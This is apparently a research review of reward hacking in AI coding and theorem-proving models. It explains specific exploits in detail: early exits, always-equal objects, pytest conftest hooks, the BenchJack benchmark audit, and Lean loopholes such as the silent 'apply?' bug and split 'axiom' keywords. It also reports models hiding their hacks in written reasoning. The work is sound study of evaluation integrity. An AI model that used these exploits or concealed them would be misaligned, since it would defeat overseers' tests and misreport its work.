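Deng and colleagues recorded when at least half of a model's attempts became hacks. More attempts per problem could make this happen sooner, as expected from the argument about first attempts. But a model that hacked more often at the start did not always reach this point sooner. Four problem orderings that the researchers selected with a simulator delayed it by 97% on average, compared with four standard orderings of the same problems.

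In the second environment, most programs that passed only the example tests were simply incorrect solutions. Programs with hardcoded answers, which return the expected output for each known input, were much rarer at first but eventually became dominant. This is plausibly because a model can use hardcoding on almost any problem, whereas a particular mistake helps only where it happens to pass the tests. A described exploit that works on every problem has the same advantage. Once a model has used it successfully on one problem, training can make the model more likely to use it on all the others.

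### Documents that called the exploits false

A small, informal follow-up tested whether a warning changes what a model learns from such documents. It took a couple of days and used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. The researcher had another model add warnings that the content was false to the beginning and end of the AISI documents. One copy of Qwen was trained on the original documents, a second on the versions with warnings, and a third on neither.

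The warnings did not stop the model from learning about the exploits. When asked about reward hacking, both copies that had read documents mentioned the exploits far more often than the copy that had read none. So describing a flaw with a disclaimer may still teach a model about it. The experiment did not test the more usual warning that an exploit is real but nobody should use it.

All three copies then went through reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and no hints in the prompt. The AISI experiment lacked this comparison. The copy trained on neither set of documents did not learn to hack in either of its runs. The other two hacked more, at broadly similar rates that varied considerably between runs.

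With only two runs per group, this could easily be chance. If every run had a 50% chance of learning to hack, regardless of what the model had read, both runs in a given group would fail to learn it a quarter of the time. The groups also differed because the copy without documents spent most of its training learning to keep its reasoning short, as the prompt required, which left less opportunity to discover anything else. And the researcher measured hacking on only ten held-out problems.

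Surprisingly, the models mostly hardcoded the expected answers in a lookup table rather than using the exploits described in their training documents. In one attempt, a copy trained on the documents with warnings wrote that "magic method overrides" were unnecessary because matching the expected values was enough. This probably referred to the always-equal exploit, in which case the model recalled it but used an easier method.

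If the increase in hacking was real, it did not come mainly from models recalling a documented flaw. The documents may have made the models more inclined to look for shortcuts, or better at following the prompt's format. A test of independence that searched only for the described exploits would have missed most of this hacking, while one that counted every kind of hack would have caught it but would not have shown that knowledge of a particular flaw was the cause.

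### Differences between model families

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a cleaner way to separate a model's inclination to use exploits from its recall of them. EleutherAI built a set of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. A separate, secure checker identified the programs that the flawed checkers had wrongly accepted. The problem descriptions contained clues to the flaws, written to look like specifications, logs or error messages, so a model could in principle work out an exploit it had never read about.

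The group first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, the models learned hacking very slowly or not at all. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty solutions that passed because the tests were not thorough enough. Without checking individual programs, the researchers could have mistaken these accidents for deliberate exploitation.

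The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13, so the models could not simply copy exploits from the training examples. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded in about 35% of cases. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find the new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had learned a strong tendency to use them unasked. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

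In EleutherAI's experiment, GPT-OSS was the model family that readily learned to hack, whereas in the AISI experiment it failed to learn this from the documents. EleutherAI trained it on worked examples and put clues in the problem descriptions, while the AISI models had only been given descriptions of the exploits and got no clues. GPT-OSS may therefore have been both able and inclined to hack in the AISI experiment, but have failed to use the information from the documents when nothing in the prompt pointed to it. No one has tested this directly, but it is consistent with both GPT-OSS models learning to hack once the prompt described the exploits.

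## SWE-bench and other public test harnesses

Researchers in the experiments above chose or built test suites they knew were vulnerable. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of whether AI agents can fix real software, has a similar but unintended flaw. Its source code is public, as are reports about how to cheat on it, so a model may have learned its weaknesses before attempting any task.

### How the harness runs a submission

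Each task starts from a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that the project's developers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the project as it was before the fix, and submits a patch, a file listing changes to the code. The harness applies the patch inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment. It restores the official test files in case the patch changed them, then runs the tests with pytest, a popular testing program for Python. The required tests include some that failed before the developers' fix and others that already passed. A grading program checks the log and accepts the submission if every required test is listed as passed.

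A test has to run the submitted code, but SWE-bench runs it in the same container, and even in the same Python process, as the tests and the code that records their results. The grading program then relies on a log that the submission could have altered. Most well-known exploits of test harnesses depend on this kind of shared environment, including the three that the UK AI Security Institute described in its training documents.

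The simplest exploit is to end the run early. When a program finishes, it returns an exit code to the operating system, and by convention zero means success. A submission that runs inside the testing program's process can shut down the whole process with an exit code of zero before the first comparison. A harness that checks only the exit code will record a pass.

A typical test calls the submitted function and checks whether the result equals the expected answer. Python lets programmers define what "equal" means for their own types of object, so another exploit is to return an object that counts as equal to anything.

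The third exploit changes each test's result after the test has run. Pytest loads any file named conftest.py that it finds in the project's test folders. Programmers use these files to share setup code between tests, but the files can also contain hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed points in a run. A hook that runs after each test can change a failure to a pass before pytest writes the log.

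Only the configuration file exploit transfers easily to SWE-bench. An early exit would probably leave the log without the lines the grading program looks for, and a real project's tests check much more than whether one value equals another.

### From copied answers to a nine-line file

The developers of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to a report on the model's GitHub page, it got about a quarter of its correct answers by finding the existing fix in each project's version history and copying it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this incident and studies how easily agents can cheat on benchmarks.

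Knowing a harness's flaws is easy to confuse with remembering a benchmark's answers from training, or with finding the answers or the grading code during the task. In this incident, IQuest-Coder-V1 found the answers during the task and used no knowledge of the harness's flaws. Deleting later changes from the version history prevents such copying, and writing new tasks makes remembered answers useless, but neither stops a model from using a configuration file that works on every task.

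The distinction also matters for counting false accepts. A copied or remembered fix is usually correct, so it inflates the model's score without adding a false accept, whereas a harness exploit gets programs accepted that fix nothing.

Wang and colleagues built an exploit of that kind by hand. SWE-bench restores the official test files but keeps any new files that the patch creates, so a nine-line configuration file in the project's main folder stays in place, and its hook marks every test as passed. In a later run through the official harness, the same file passed all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that professional developers had screened for quality. Because the file needs no information about the task, a model could learn the trick once from a document and use it on any task.

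### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to search for such flaws automatically. It directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in the main experiments) to attack a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark assigns scores, then looks for eight types of flaw, such as poor isolation or answers left within the agent's reach. Finally, it writes an exploit and refines it until the score stops rising. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. It may not use remembered answers.

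The audit covered ten benchmarks in programming, web browsing, computer use and related areas. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit achieved a near-perfect score without solving any tasks, and on AgentBench it succeeded on 300 of 903 tasks. One flaw, in FrontierSWE, let an agent write a winning score into the file where the harness would later look for the result. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single flaw affecting the whole benchmark was enough to make its score meaningless.

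These results show that the flaws exist and that a capable agent can exploit them if asked. They don't show how often a model would do so when asked to fix a bug, because BenchJack's agent had the source code, a list of flaw types and instructions to cheat. They also don't show whether Claude Code worked out the exploits from the source code alone or also drew on material about pytest hooks in its training data.

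The paper also adds to the text that future models could be trained on. It describes all ten exploits in detail, and BenchJack's published instructions include the SWE-bench exploit as a worked example. A model trained on this text wouldn't need to audit the benchmarks to find these exploits.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. Almost every repair stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack often found another when it attacked the repaired versions. The table shows how many tasks it could exploit in seven of the benchmarks.

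| Benchmark | Tasks | Exploited before repair | Exploited after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 731 | 171 |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| SkillsBench | 88 | 79 | 79 |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 74 | 74 |
| NetArena | 5,030 | 5,000 | 3,487 |
| AgentBench | 903 | 300 | 135 |
| OSWorld | 369 | 369 | 29 |

SWE-bench Verified also remained highly vulnerable. Its repaired harness rejected patches containing the known configuration file, but hooks in subfolders got past the filter, and the grading program still relied on the log. In SkillsBench, the repair deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit padded its files with comments to reach that size.

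The repair to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, worked better because it changed the design, moving the log-reading program outside the container and cutting off network access. The remaining 171 exploits worked only on Python projects. Most of them placed the configuration file in a subfolder, which the clean-up missed because it checked only the main folder.

After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of tasks were exploitable in each of the four benchmarks with the soundest designs. BenchJack found no further exploits in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though undiscovered ones may remain. For the other benchmarks, Wang and colleagues concluded that repairs to the code can't make up for running the agent and the evaluator in the same place.

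Blocking the published version of an exploit may still help against a generator that only copies exploits from its training data, but it does little against one that can find other ways to use the same weakness, since most of the new exploits in this audit were variations on the old ones.

### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University trained models on documents about the three exploits and judged each submission with two evaluators. The leaky one puts the submitted files in the same folder as up to ten pytest tests and runs pytest there. The strict one loads the submission in a separate process without pytest, calls the required function directly on the same inputs, and compares the returned values as text with the same expected answers.

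All three exploits fail under the strict evaluator. A program that exits early returns no value, which counts as a failure. An always-equal object fails because its text doesn't match the expected answer. The configuration file has no effect because nothing loads it.

A program with hardcoded answers, however, can pass both evaluators, because both use the same test cases. The two Qwen models in the study earned most of their strict passes this way. The gap between the two pass rates therefore mainly reflects exploits of the harness, while weaknesses in the test cases affect both rates. This is why the researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it also used one of the three exploits. They inspected 400 submissions labelled as early-exit or configuration-file hacks, and all the labels were correct.

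In one version of the experiment, the models were trained by reinforcement learning on 1,461 difficult programming problems with a prompt that described the exploits. The prompt's five variants ranged from a request to hack to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AI would do so. Under every variant, the leaky pass rate rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, and almost all the passing submissions were hacks, mainly early exits. Prohibiting hacking delayed and modestly reduced it but did not prevent it.

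The models' written reasoning often didn't accurately describe what they were doing. When the prompt prohibited hacking, the two Qwen models concealed or disguised nearly all their hacks. The smaller one sometimes described an early exit as a way to *prevent* reward hacking, although it correctly identified the same trick when asked about it in general. The models that had learned about the exploits from documents gave no sign of the hack, or gave it an innocent purpose, in about 30% of cases for the Qwen models and nearly 100% for Llama and Gemma. Nothing in the training rewarded concealment. So if a model's reasoning doesn't mention an exploit, that is only weak evidence that the model found it by accident.

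### Whether the models needed to be told

The study reported no hacking rates for its control models, but the two trained with reinforcement learning and not on the documents had evidently not learned to use any of the three exploits reliably. Any one of the exploits would have let them pass many problems, yet they passed even the exploitable evaluator so rarely that the researchers had to give them extra attempts to collect enough passing programs. The models trained on the documents without reinforcement learning also rarely passed.

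What these 12- and 14-billion-parameter models had learned about pytest in their original training was apparently not enough. They had to be told about the exploits, in documents or in the prompt, and then rewarded for using them. Among these studies, this is the clearest evidence that knowledge of a harness's flaws matters in itself. The evidence is limited because the paper gives no exact pass rates for the controls and larger models may behave differently. The prompt also stated that pytest would automatically load any extra files the models created, which comes close to pointing out the third exploit.

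Hu and colleagues also tested fourteen other models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, without training them on the exploits. In one control condition, each model received programs that one of the models trained only with reinforcement learning had written for other problems, then made one attempt at a new problem. None of the fourteen produced a confirmed hack in roughly 2,900 submissions each.

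If n independent trials produce no hacks, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Here that limit is about 0.1%, or somewhat higher after accounting for repeated submissions on the same 163 problems. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 draws would have a 63% chance of containing at least one hack.

The rate also depends heavily on what else is in the prompt. Five example programs of the kind that led Claude Opus 4.7 to hack so often had a similar effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which hacked in 72% of submissions, and a weaker effect on Claude Opus 5, which hacked in 16%. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the exploit on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it could revise its program in response to the error messages, it used one of the exploits in 15–25% of cases. These rates don't measure lost independence, because the prompt supplied the exploit, but they show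 that a rate near zero in one setting is a poor guide to a model's ability to hack.

The rates stayed low when the models worked from an honest plan and could revise their programs after each failure. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked on none of the problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked on 1%. This test did not include GPT-5.5.

### Tampering and lookups during training

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) used an automated reviewer to look for suspicious behaviour in one of its models during training on tasks similar to those in SWE-bench. The reviewer checked the commands, file edits and network requests in each run. The team had already removed later changes from the version histories and disabled network access where a task didn't need it.

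| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8% | 41% |
| Tampering with the tests or expected answers | 4% | 47% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30% | 52% |
| Searching the version history | 21% | 57% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4% | 72% |

The runs that tampered with the harness passed 41% of the time, which is less often than average. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that its precautions had reduced the benefit of tampering. But a model may tamper mainly when it is stuck on a hard problem, and it might have passed even less often without tampering. The figures don't show how much tampering helped because they don't compare runs on equally difficult tasks.

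Of the rates in this section, the 8% most directly measures how often a model interferes with a harness without being asked to. But because the model could inspect the harness during the task, the rate doesn't show whether it found a weakness by reading the code, recalled a trick from its training data, or did both.

*The Verification Horizon* reports that after reinforcement learning without monitoring, the model showed suspicious behaviour in 51% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. With a monitor that penalised such behaviour during training, the rate was 2%. The monitor mostly watched for attempts to look up answers, such as searching for the developers' original fix or opening a web page that displayed it. The 51% is therefore mainly evidence of the model finding answers during the task, as IQuest-Coder-V1 had done, and not a rate of harness exploitation.

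Without monitoring, the model passed 78% of the tasks, but more than half of those passes involved suspicious behaviour. With monitoring, it passed only 66% and would have ranked lower on a leaderboard, even though the share of tasks it passed without suspicious behaviour rose from 36% to 65%.

Models can also interfere with graders outside training. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked in more than 30% of evaluation runs. For example, they inspected the program that had called their code and replaced parts of it while it ran. Both are general programming techniques that a model can apply to a grader it has never encountered.

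### Exploiting tests that the agent can see

An agent can also cheat without touching the harness. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging in size from a data-reading program to an operating-system kernel. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The instructions did not encourage cheating, and the harness had no planted flaw.

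Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 43–48 percentage points, depending on how the system searched for better versions of the program. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the task's code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Most of the gap looks accidental, although Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database program that could join two tables and could group results, but couldn't do both in the same query. The agent had written each feature separately, and the visible tests never combined them.

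In one deliberate exploit, OpenAI's Codex, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

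The agent needed only the tests it could see to build this table. It may have read about similar tricks in training, but nothing in the experiment suggests it needed to, so the case is evidence that the agent found the weakness by reading the checker during the task.

### How much ordinary error hides

Newer models still submit many wrong programs that pass benchmark tests. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 submissions that had passed the official tests of five programming benchmarks. The submissions came from models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each one, an AI auditor wrote new tests based on the task description and kept only those that the official solution passed. If the submission failed one of these tests, a second AI model checked whether the task had required the tested behaviour.

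Of the passing submissions, 34.4% violated a requirement of their task. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

These figures show that the tests are incomplete, but not that the models knew about flaws in the harness. Many of the errors were overlooked cases. A few were deliberate. For example, one program had to produce a compressed file smaller than the original, and it cut off the end of the file whenever compression hadn't made it small enough. This passed the test but left the file unreadable. Yao and colleagues looked for deliberate hacks but don't report a separate count.

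With so many ordinary errors, the effect of knowing about a flaw can be hard to detect. On SWE-bench Verified, 61 of 1,000 submissions passed the official tests but failed the audit, a false-accept rate of about 6.1% per submission. Suppose that a generator with no knowledge of the harness had this rate, and that reading about the harness led another to exploit it in one additional submission out of every 1,000. The second generator's rate would be 6.2%, and the loss of independence would be

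log₂(6.2/6.1) ≈ 0.02 bits.

No study of this size could detect such a difference in the overall rate. Even a generator that submitted only wrong programs and got every one past the harness would have lost only log₂(100/6.1), or about 4 bits. The generator in the invented example at the start could lose 13 bits because its checker almost never accepted a bad proposal by accident.

Because these test suites accept many incorrect submissions, comparing how often two generators exploit the harness is more informative than comparing all their false accepts. One additional exploit per 1,000 submissions is a large change if the starting rate is one in a million. Researchers can count these exploits separately by using a pair of evaluators like Hu and colleagues', which share the same test cases but differ in whether the submission can interfere with the verdict.

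## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the loopholes outside Lean's kernel

Proof assistants leave less room for accidental passes than test suites do, because they check every step of an argument. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that many AI mathematics projects use, a small core program called the kernel checks every finished proof. The exploits in this section took advantage of the software around the kernel rather than the kernel itself. That software determines what the kernel receives and how the result gets back to a training run.

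### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a theorem statement and a proof, usually written with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "search the library for a fact that fits here". Lean runs the tactics in sequence to build a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's logic. The kernel checks that this term proves the statement. If it does, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use.

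Tactics don't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof term. But as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the kernel certifies only that a term proves a particular formal statement. It can't check whether the statement matches the intended problem or whether the program that reports the result works properly.

In a training run, that program sends each file to Lean and turns the messages it gets back into a reward. It may count a proof as successful if there are no errors and no warning about a missing step. A more careful program also asks Lean which axioms (statements accepted without proof) the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. Code outside the kernel produces both the messages and the axiom list.

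### Files that compile without proving their claim

The simplest loophole is the word "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a proof they haven't finished. Lean compiles the file with a warning and fills the gap with an axiom that, according to Lean's documentation, "can be used to prove anything". This does no harm as long as the checker looks for the warning or the axiom.

A file can also add an axiom, such as one asserting a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Some checkers search the source text for this. The one in *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) rejects proofs that contain "sorry" or introduce new axioms. A metaprogram, which is code inside a proof file that builds or changes what the proof assistant has to check, can probably get past such a search. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's benchmark submission that joined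 "ax" and "iom" during compilation, so the keyword never appeared in the source.

With the tactic "native_decide", Lean compiles a question into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer through another special axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

*Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, which Wieser (2025) posted in March, shows how to combine these loopholes. The method adds a contradictory axiom, uses it to make the compiler replace 1 with 2, and then uses "native_decide" to prove by computation that 1 equals 2. The axiom list showed the axiom behind "native_decide" but not the contradictory one.

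Redefining notation changes what a theorem states but leaves its proof valid. David Xu posted an example in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion in the Lean community's archived chat. He redefined Lean's name for the square root function as a function that returns its input unchanged, then proved that √2 = 2. The proof needs no axioms, and the kernel correctly accepts it because the statement it checks is only that 2 equals 2.

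### The "apply?" proofs

In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, in versions with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported that the model had solved 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, far more than any earlier system. The next day a reader noticed that both sample Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic "apply?" and seemed to prove nothing of substance.

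"apply?" searches Lean's library for facts that might help and prints suggestions. People use it while writing a proof and then replace it with one of the suggestions. If no suggestion completes the step, "apply?" fills the gap as "sorry" would, and Lean normally gives the same warning.

One sample problem from 2005 asks for a proof that *ab* ≤ *n*, where *a* and *b* are the dimensions of a certain block in an *n* × *n* matrix. The 7-billion-parameter model converted both sides into cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, and back into ordinary numbers. It then used "apply?" on the resulting inequality, which was the original theorem in different notation.

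The exploit depended on the detour through cardinals. Lean sorts types into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes, and the conversion left one of these levels unspecified. Lean should have reported this as an error. But in Lean 4.9, which DeepSeek used, "apply?" marked its gap in a way meant for errors Lean has already reported, and this suppressed the messages that followed. The universe error still stopped the process before Lean could warn about "sorry" or send the theorem to the kernel. Lean therefore finished without reporting an error or a "sorry" warning, even though it had not produced a theorem. Thomas Zhu reduced the trick to a three-line "proof" of a contradiction, which he posted in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (2025).

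The same fault turned up in one of the 439 solutions that DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems. Participants in Jiang's discussion ran various checks on the faulty proofs and on reduced examples:

| Check in Lean 4.9 | Result |
|---|---|
| Code editor | No error or "sorry" warning |
| Ordinary build | No error or "sorry" warning |
| lean4checker, which runs a compiled file through the kernel again | No error |
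| Axiom list | "Unknown constant" |
| Autograder for students' homework | Theorem not found |
| SafeVerify, a stricter proof checker | Theorem not found |

Even running the kernel again didn't catch the problem, because the theorem was missing from the compiled file and the kernel had nothing to reject. The checks that worked looked for the theorem by name. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, said its checker relied on warning messages and the new version should be using the same method. That would explain why DeepSeek's software counted these proofs as successes.

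While investigating, Zhu found a separate bug in the axiom list of Lean 4.19. When a theorem failed because of a universe error, Lean reported the error but left the theorem's name in an internal record. The axiom list then showed the theorem as depending on no axioms, even if its proof was just "sorry". DeepSeek's model can't have exploited this bug, because it used Lean 4.9. But one check isn't enough, since only the axiom list revealed the problem in 4.9 and only the build did in 4.19. Zhu recommended using both.

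Participants could reproduce the silent "apply?" failure only in versions up to 4.12, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to 4.20.

The loophole had little effect on DeepSeek's main results. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on the 49 proofs that DeepSeek submitted, and all of them passed. However, he found that mistakes in two of the formal statements made them much too easy, which reduced the total to 47.

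### Exploit or accident

Jason Rute, a researcher at the AI company Mistral, said the miniF2F proof was probably a case of an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean, which he at first called a "soundness bug". The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that a soundness bug is an error in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, and here the kernel had accepted nothing. He thought the main bug was in DeepSeek's own software, which never checked that the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute dropped the term but replied that 99% of Lean users don't run an external checker either.

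Massot was right about the kernel, and the distinction matters to anyone deciding what to repair. It matters less for judging the generator, because the checker in DeepSeek's training was the whole chain from Lean to the reward, and that chain accepted bad proofs.

Participants also disagreed about what the model had learned. Zhu initially attributed the episode to coincidence and ordinary reward hacking, since a model has to write "apply?" only once to discover that it works. Rute wondered why the model hadn't then used it everywhere. The next day Zhu worked out that the cardinals were essential to the trick and took back much of what he had said. The smaller model had used them "completely out of the blue", and he now suspected that it had discovered the bug. DeepSeek's paper had presented the smaller model's use of cardinals as a skill that the larger one lacked.

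DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. The company acknowledged that the smaller model had used the bug to pass several Putnam problems, and described the behaviour as "noticeably absent" from the larger model's output. The developer of SafeVerify, who posts as GasStationManager, pointed out that the faulty miniF2F proof had probably come from the larger model. DeepSeek had removed the file and lowered that model's score in the relevant category from 18 to 17.

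The miniF2F proof looks more like an accident. The model used "apply?" on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, a famous result that a person might well look up in the library. But it wrote the exponent 1/*m* with whole-number division, which rounds it down to 0 whenever *m* is greater than 1. This made the step false, so nothing in the library could have proved it. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), Rute suggested that the model may have treated "apply?" as a legitimate step. Nobody outside DeepSeek could check this, because the model's written reasoning for the proof wasn't public.

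The evidence suggests that training led the smaller model to use the trick habitually, while the larger model probably found it by chance. Both could use it without understanding why it worked.

### What recall would have looked like

The models could have produced these proofs without having read about the flaw. "apply?" is an ordinary tactic that appears in documentation and forum questions, and the cardinal functions belong to Lean's standard mathematics library. A model that imitates such text will occasionally use both in the same proof. If that happens on a problem it can't otherwise solve, DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, strongly reinforces the lone success. Huajian Xin had seen no use of "apply?" in the previous model's proofs, which is consistent with the behavior having developed during the new model's training.

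The timing also makes it less likely that the model recalled the combination from its training data. Zhu described it publicly on 2 May 2025, after DeepSeek had released the model, and nobody in the discussion cited an earlier description. But people had already discussed how "apply?" can close a step with a hidden "sorry", so the training data may have included that half of the trick.

It would be stronger evidence if a model reproduced the steps of Wieser's recipe in the right order on its first attempts, before any reward had encouraged it. The recipe had been public since March 2025, and its steps make no sense as mathematics, so imitation of ordinary proofs would be a poor explanation. Written reasoning that mentioned the bug report would be stronger still. The submission that assembled the word "axiom" from two pieces comes closer to this kind of evidence than DeepSeek's proofs do,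 because splitting the word only helps to get past a text search. But disguising forbidden words is a common trick in many programming languages, so the agent could have done it without reading anything about Lean's checkers.

A proper test of independence would compare DeepSeek's model with a similar one that had read nothing about Lean's "sorry" warnings and count how often each combined "apply?" with a universe error before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek hasn't published its training code, and no one has reported such a comparison.

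A Lean file can also run operating system commands, so Xu worried about a more drastic exploit in which a model tampers with the test program to make it always report success. Zhu thought this very unlikely because no such attack appeared in the training data. Alex Meiburg replied that the model had certainly seen Lean code that communicates with the operating system, and that it might first run a harmless command to calculate a large number and develop the habit from there. Zhu accepted the criticism. Removing descriptions of an exploit from the training data may therefore achieve little if a model can assemble the exploit from ordinary programming knowledge.

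### SafeVerify and Comparator

SafeVerify compares two compiled files, the submission and one that contains the required theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof. It runs the submission through the kernel again, looks up the theorem by name, compares its statement with the required one and allows only the three standard axioms. SafeVerify rejected Xu's proof about √2 because the submitted theorem had a different statement.

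GasStationManager also ran SafeVerify on the published miniF2F solutions of Kimina-Prover, another model trained to write Lean proofs. Eleven used "native_decide", and all the others passed. Those eleven proofs rely on software beyond the kernel, but they aren't necessarily wrong. In the example that GasStationManager examined with the help of OpenAI's o3, the tactic only counted the elements of a small set. The model needn't have recalled a loophole to use "native_decide", because it is a convenient way to finish a calculation.

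GasStationManager also asked o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to judge proofs by reading them. Both noticed the faulty "apply?" step, but both rejected a valid proof from the same collection. GasStationManager also suggested planting false theorems in the training data, so that an accepted proof of one would signal a problem.

SafeVerify starts from a file that Lean has already compiled, and compiling a file can run any code it contains. Lean's reference manual warns that a malicious file could compromise the computer at this stage, after which no further check could be trusted. The manual recommends lean4checker for routine protection and Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, as the "gold standard" against malicious proofs.

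Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do. It then exports the theorems and proof terms to a file for the kernel to check. Because this file contains only data, a metaprogram in the submission cannot run during the final check. The documentation of the *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which now uses Comparator, describes the same sequence. The repair to SWE-bench Pro followed a similar principle by moving the log-reading program outside the container. Comparator can also run a second, separately written kernel, which offers some protection against kernel bugs.

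Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the "apply?" bug among the problems that Comparator doesn't solve. That seems too pessimistic, because Comparator compares the named theorem with the required statement, and a missing theorem should fail the comparison as it did in SafeVerify.

### What AXLE leaves out

A single step of reinforcement learning can produce thousands of proofs to check, so speed matters. Xin and colleagues built AXLE, a cloud service for checking and editing Lean proofs, for the company Axiom Math. Its proof checker rejects "sorry", non-standard axioms, altered statements and code marked as unsafe. To save time, it assumes the kernel has already checked everything in Lean's environment and doesn't run the kernel again.

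AXLE's checker took a median of 0.97 seconds on 1,000 ordinary requests to the service, compared with 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 95.7 for Comparator. AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished within ten minutes. SafeVerify disagreed with AXLE on seven requests, but only because of how Lean names private helper theorems in different files. Xin and colleagues found no request that AXLE had wrongly accepted.

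This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AXLE and Comparator both rejected 880 of the 938 submissions, leaving only 58 accepted. No errors were found among those, but with so small a sample, up to about 5% of the proofs AXLE accepts could still be bad. The requests also came from clients that AXLE's developers regard as cooperative. A model in training may submit very different proofs once it has found an exploit that works.

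The loophole that AXLE leaves open is also public. Xin and colleagues print a short metaprogram that switches off kernel checking, inserts a contradiction into the environment and gets AXLE to accept it. They took it from the published tests for lean4checker, and SafeVerify and Comparator come with similar tests. A future generator trained on this text could learn which defence AXLE omits. Xin and colleagues advise anyone who checks untrusted proofs to add a stricter checker, but a training run that did this for every proof would lose most of AXLE's speed. As a compromise, Rute had earlier proposed using a fast checker during training, with periodic strict checks, and strictly checking all published results.

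### Nine ways to cheat in LongCat-Flash-Prover

DeepSeek's case involved only a few known proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a later case at the Chinese company Meituan, in which cheating took over a training run. A 560-billion-parameter model was learning to prove theorems by reinforcement learning when its success rate jumped at around the 80th step. The checker accepted any file that compiled and kept the target theorem the same, so the model could change everything else in the file.

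The team identified nine patterns of cheating. Some were the loopholes described above, such as added axioms, metaprograms and redefined concepts. In others, the model made Lean stop processing the file before the theorem, or added a contradictory assumption that applied to the whole file. None of the nine involves "native_decide", which one of the team's own sample proof outlines uses to compute the least common multiple of 8 and 3.

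The team wrote a new check that compares the structure of the submitted file with that of the original problem, then resumed training from step 80. They tested the cheating model and the retrained one on 1,024 training problems:

| Requirements met | Cheating model, step 100 | Retrained model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| File compiles and target theorem is unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
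| Also passes the new check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

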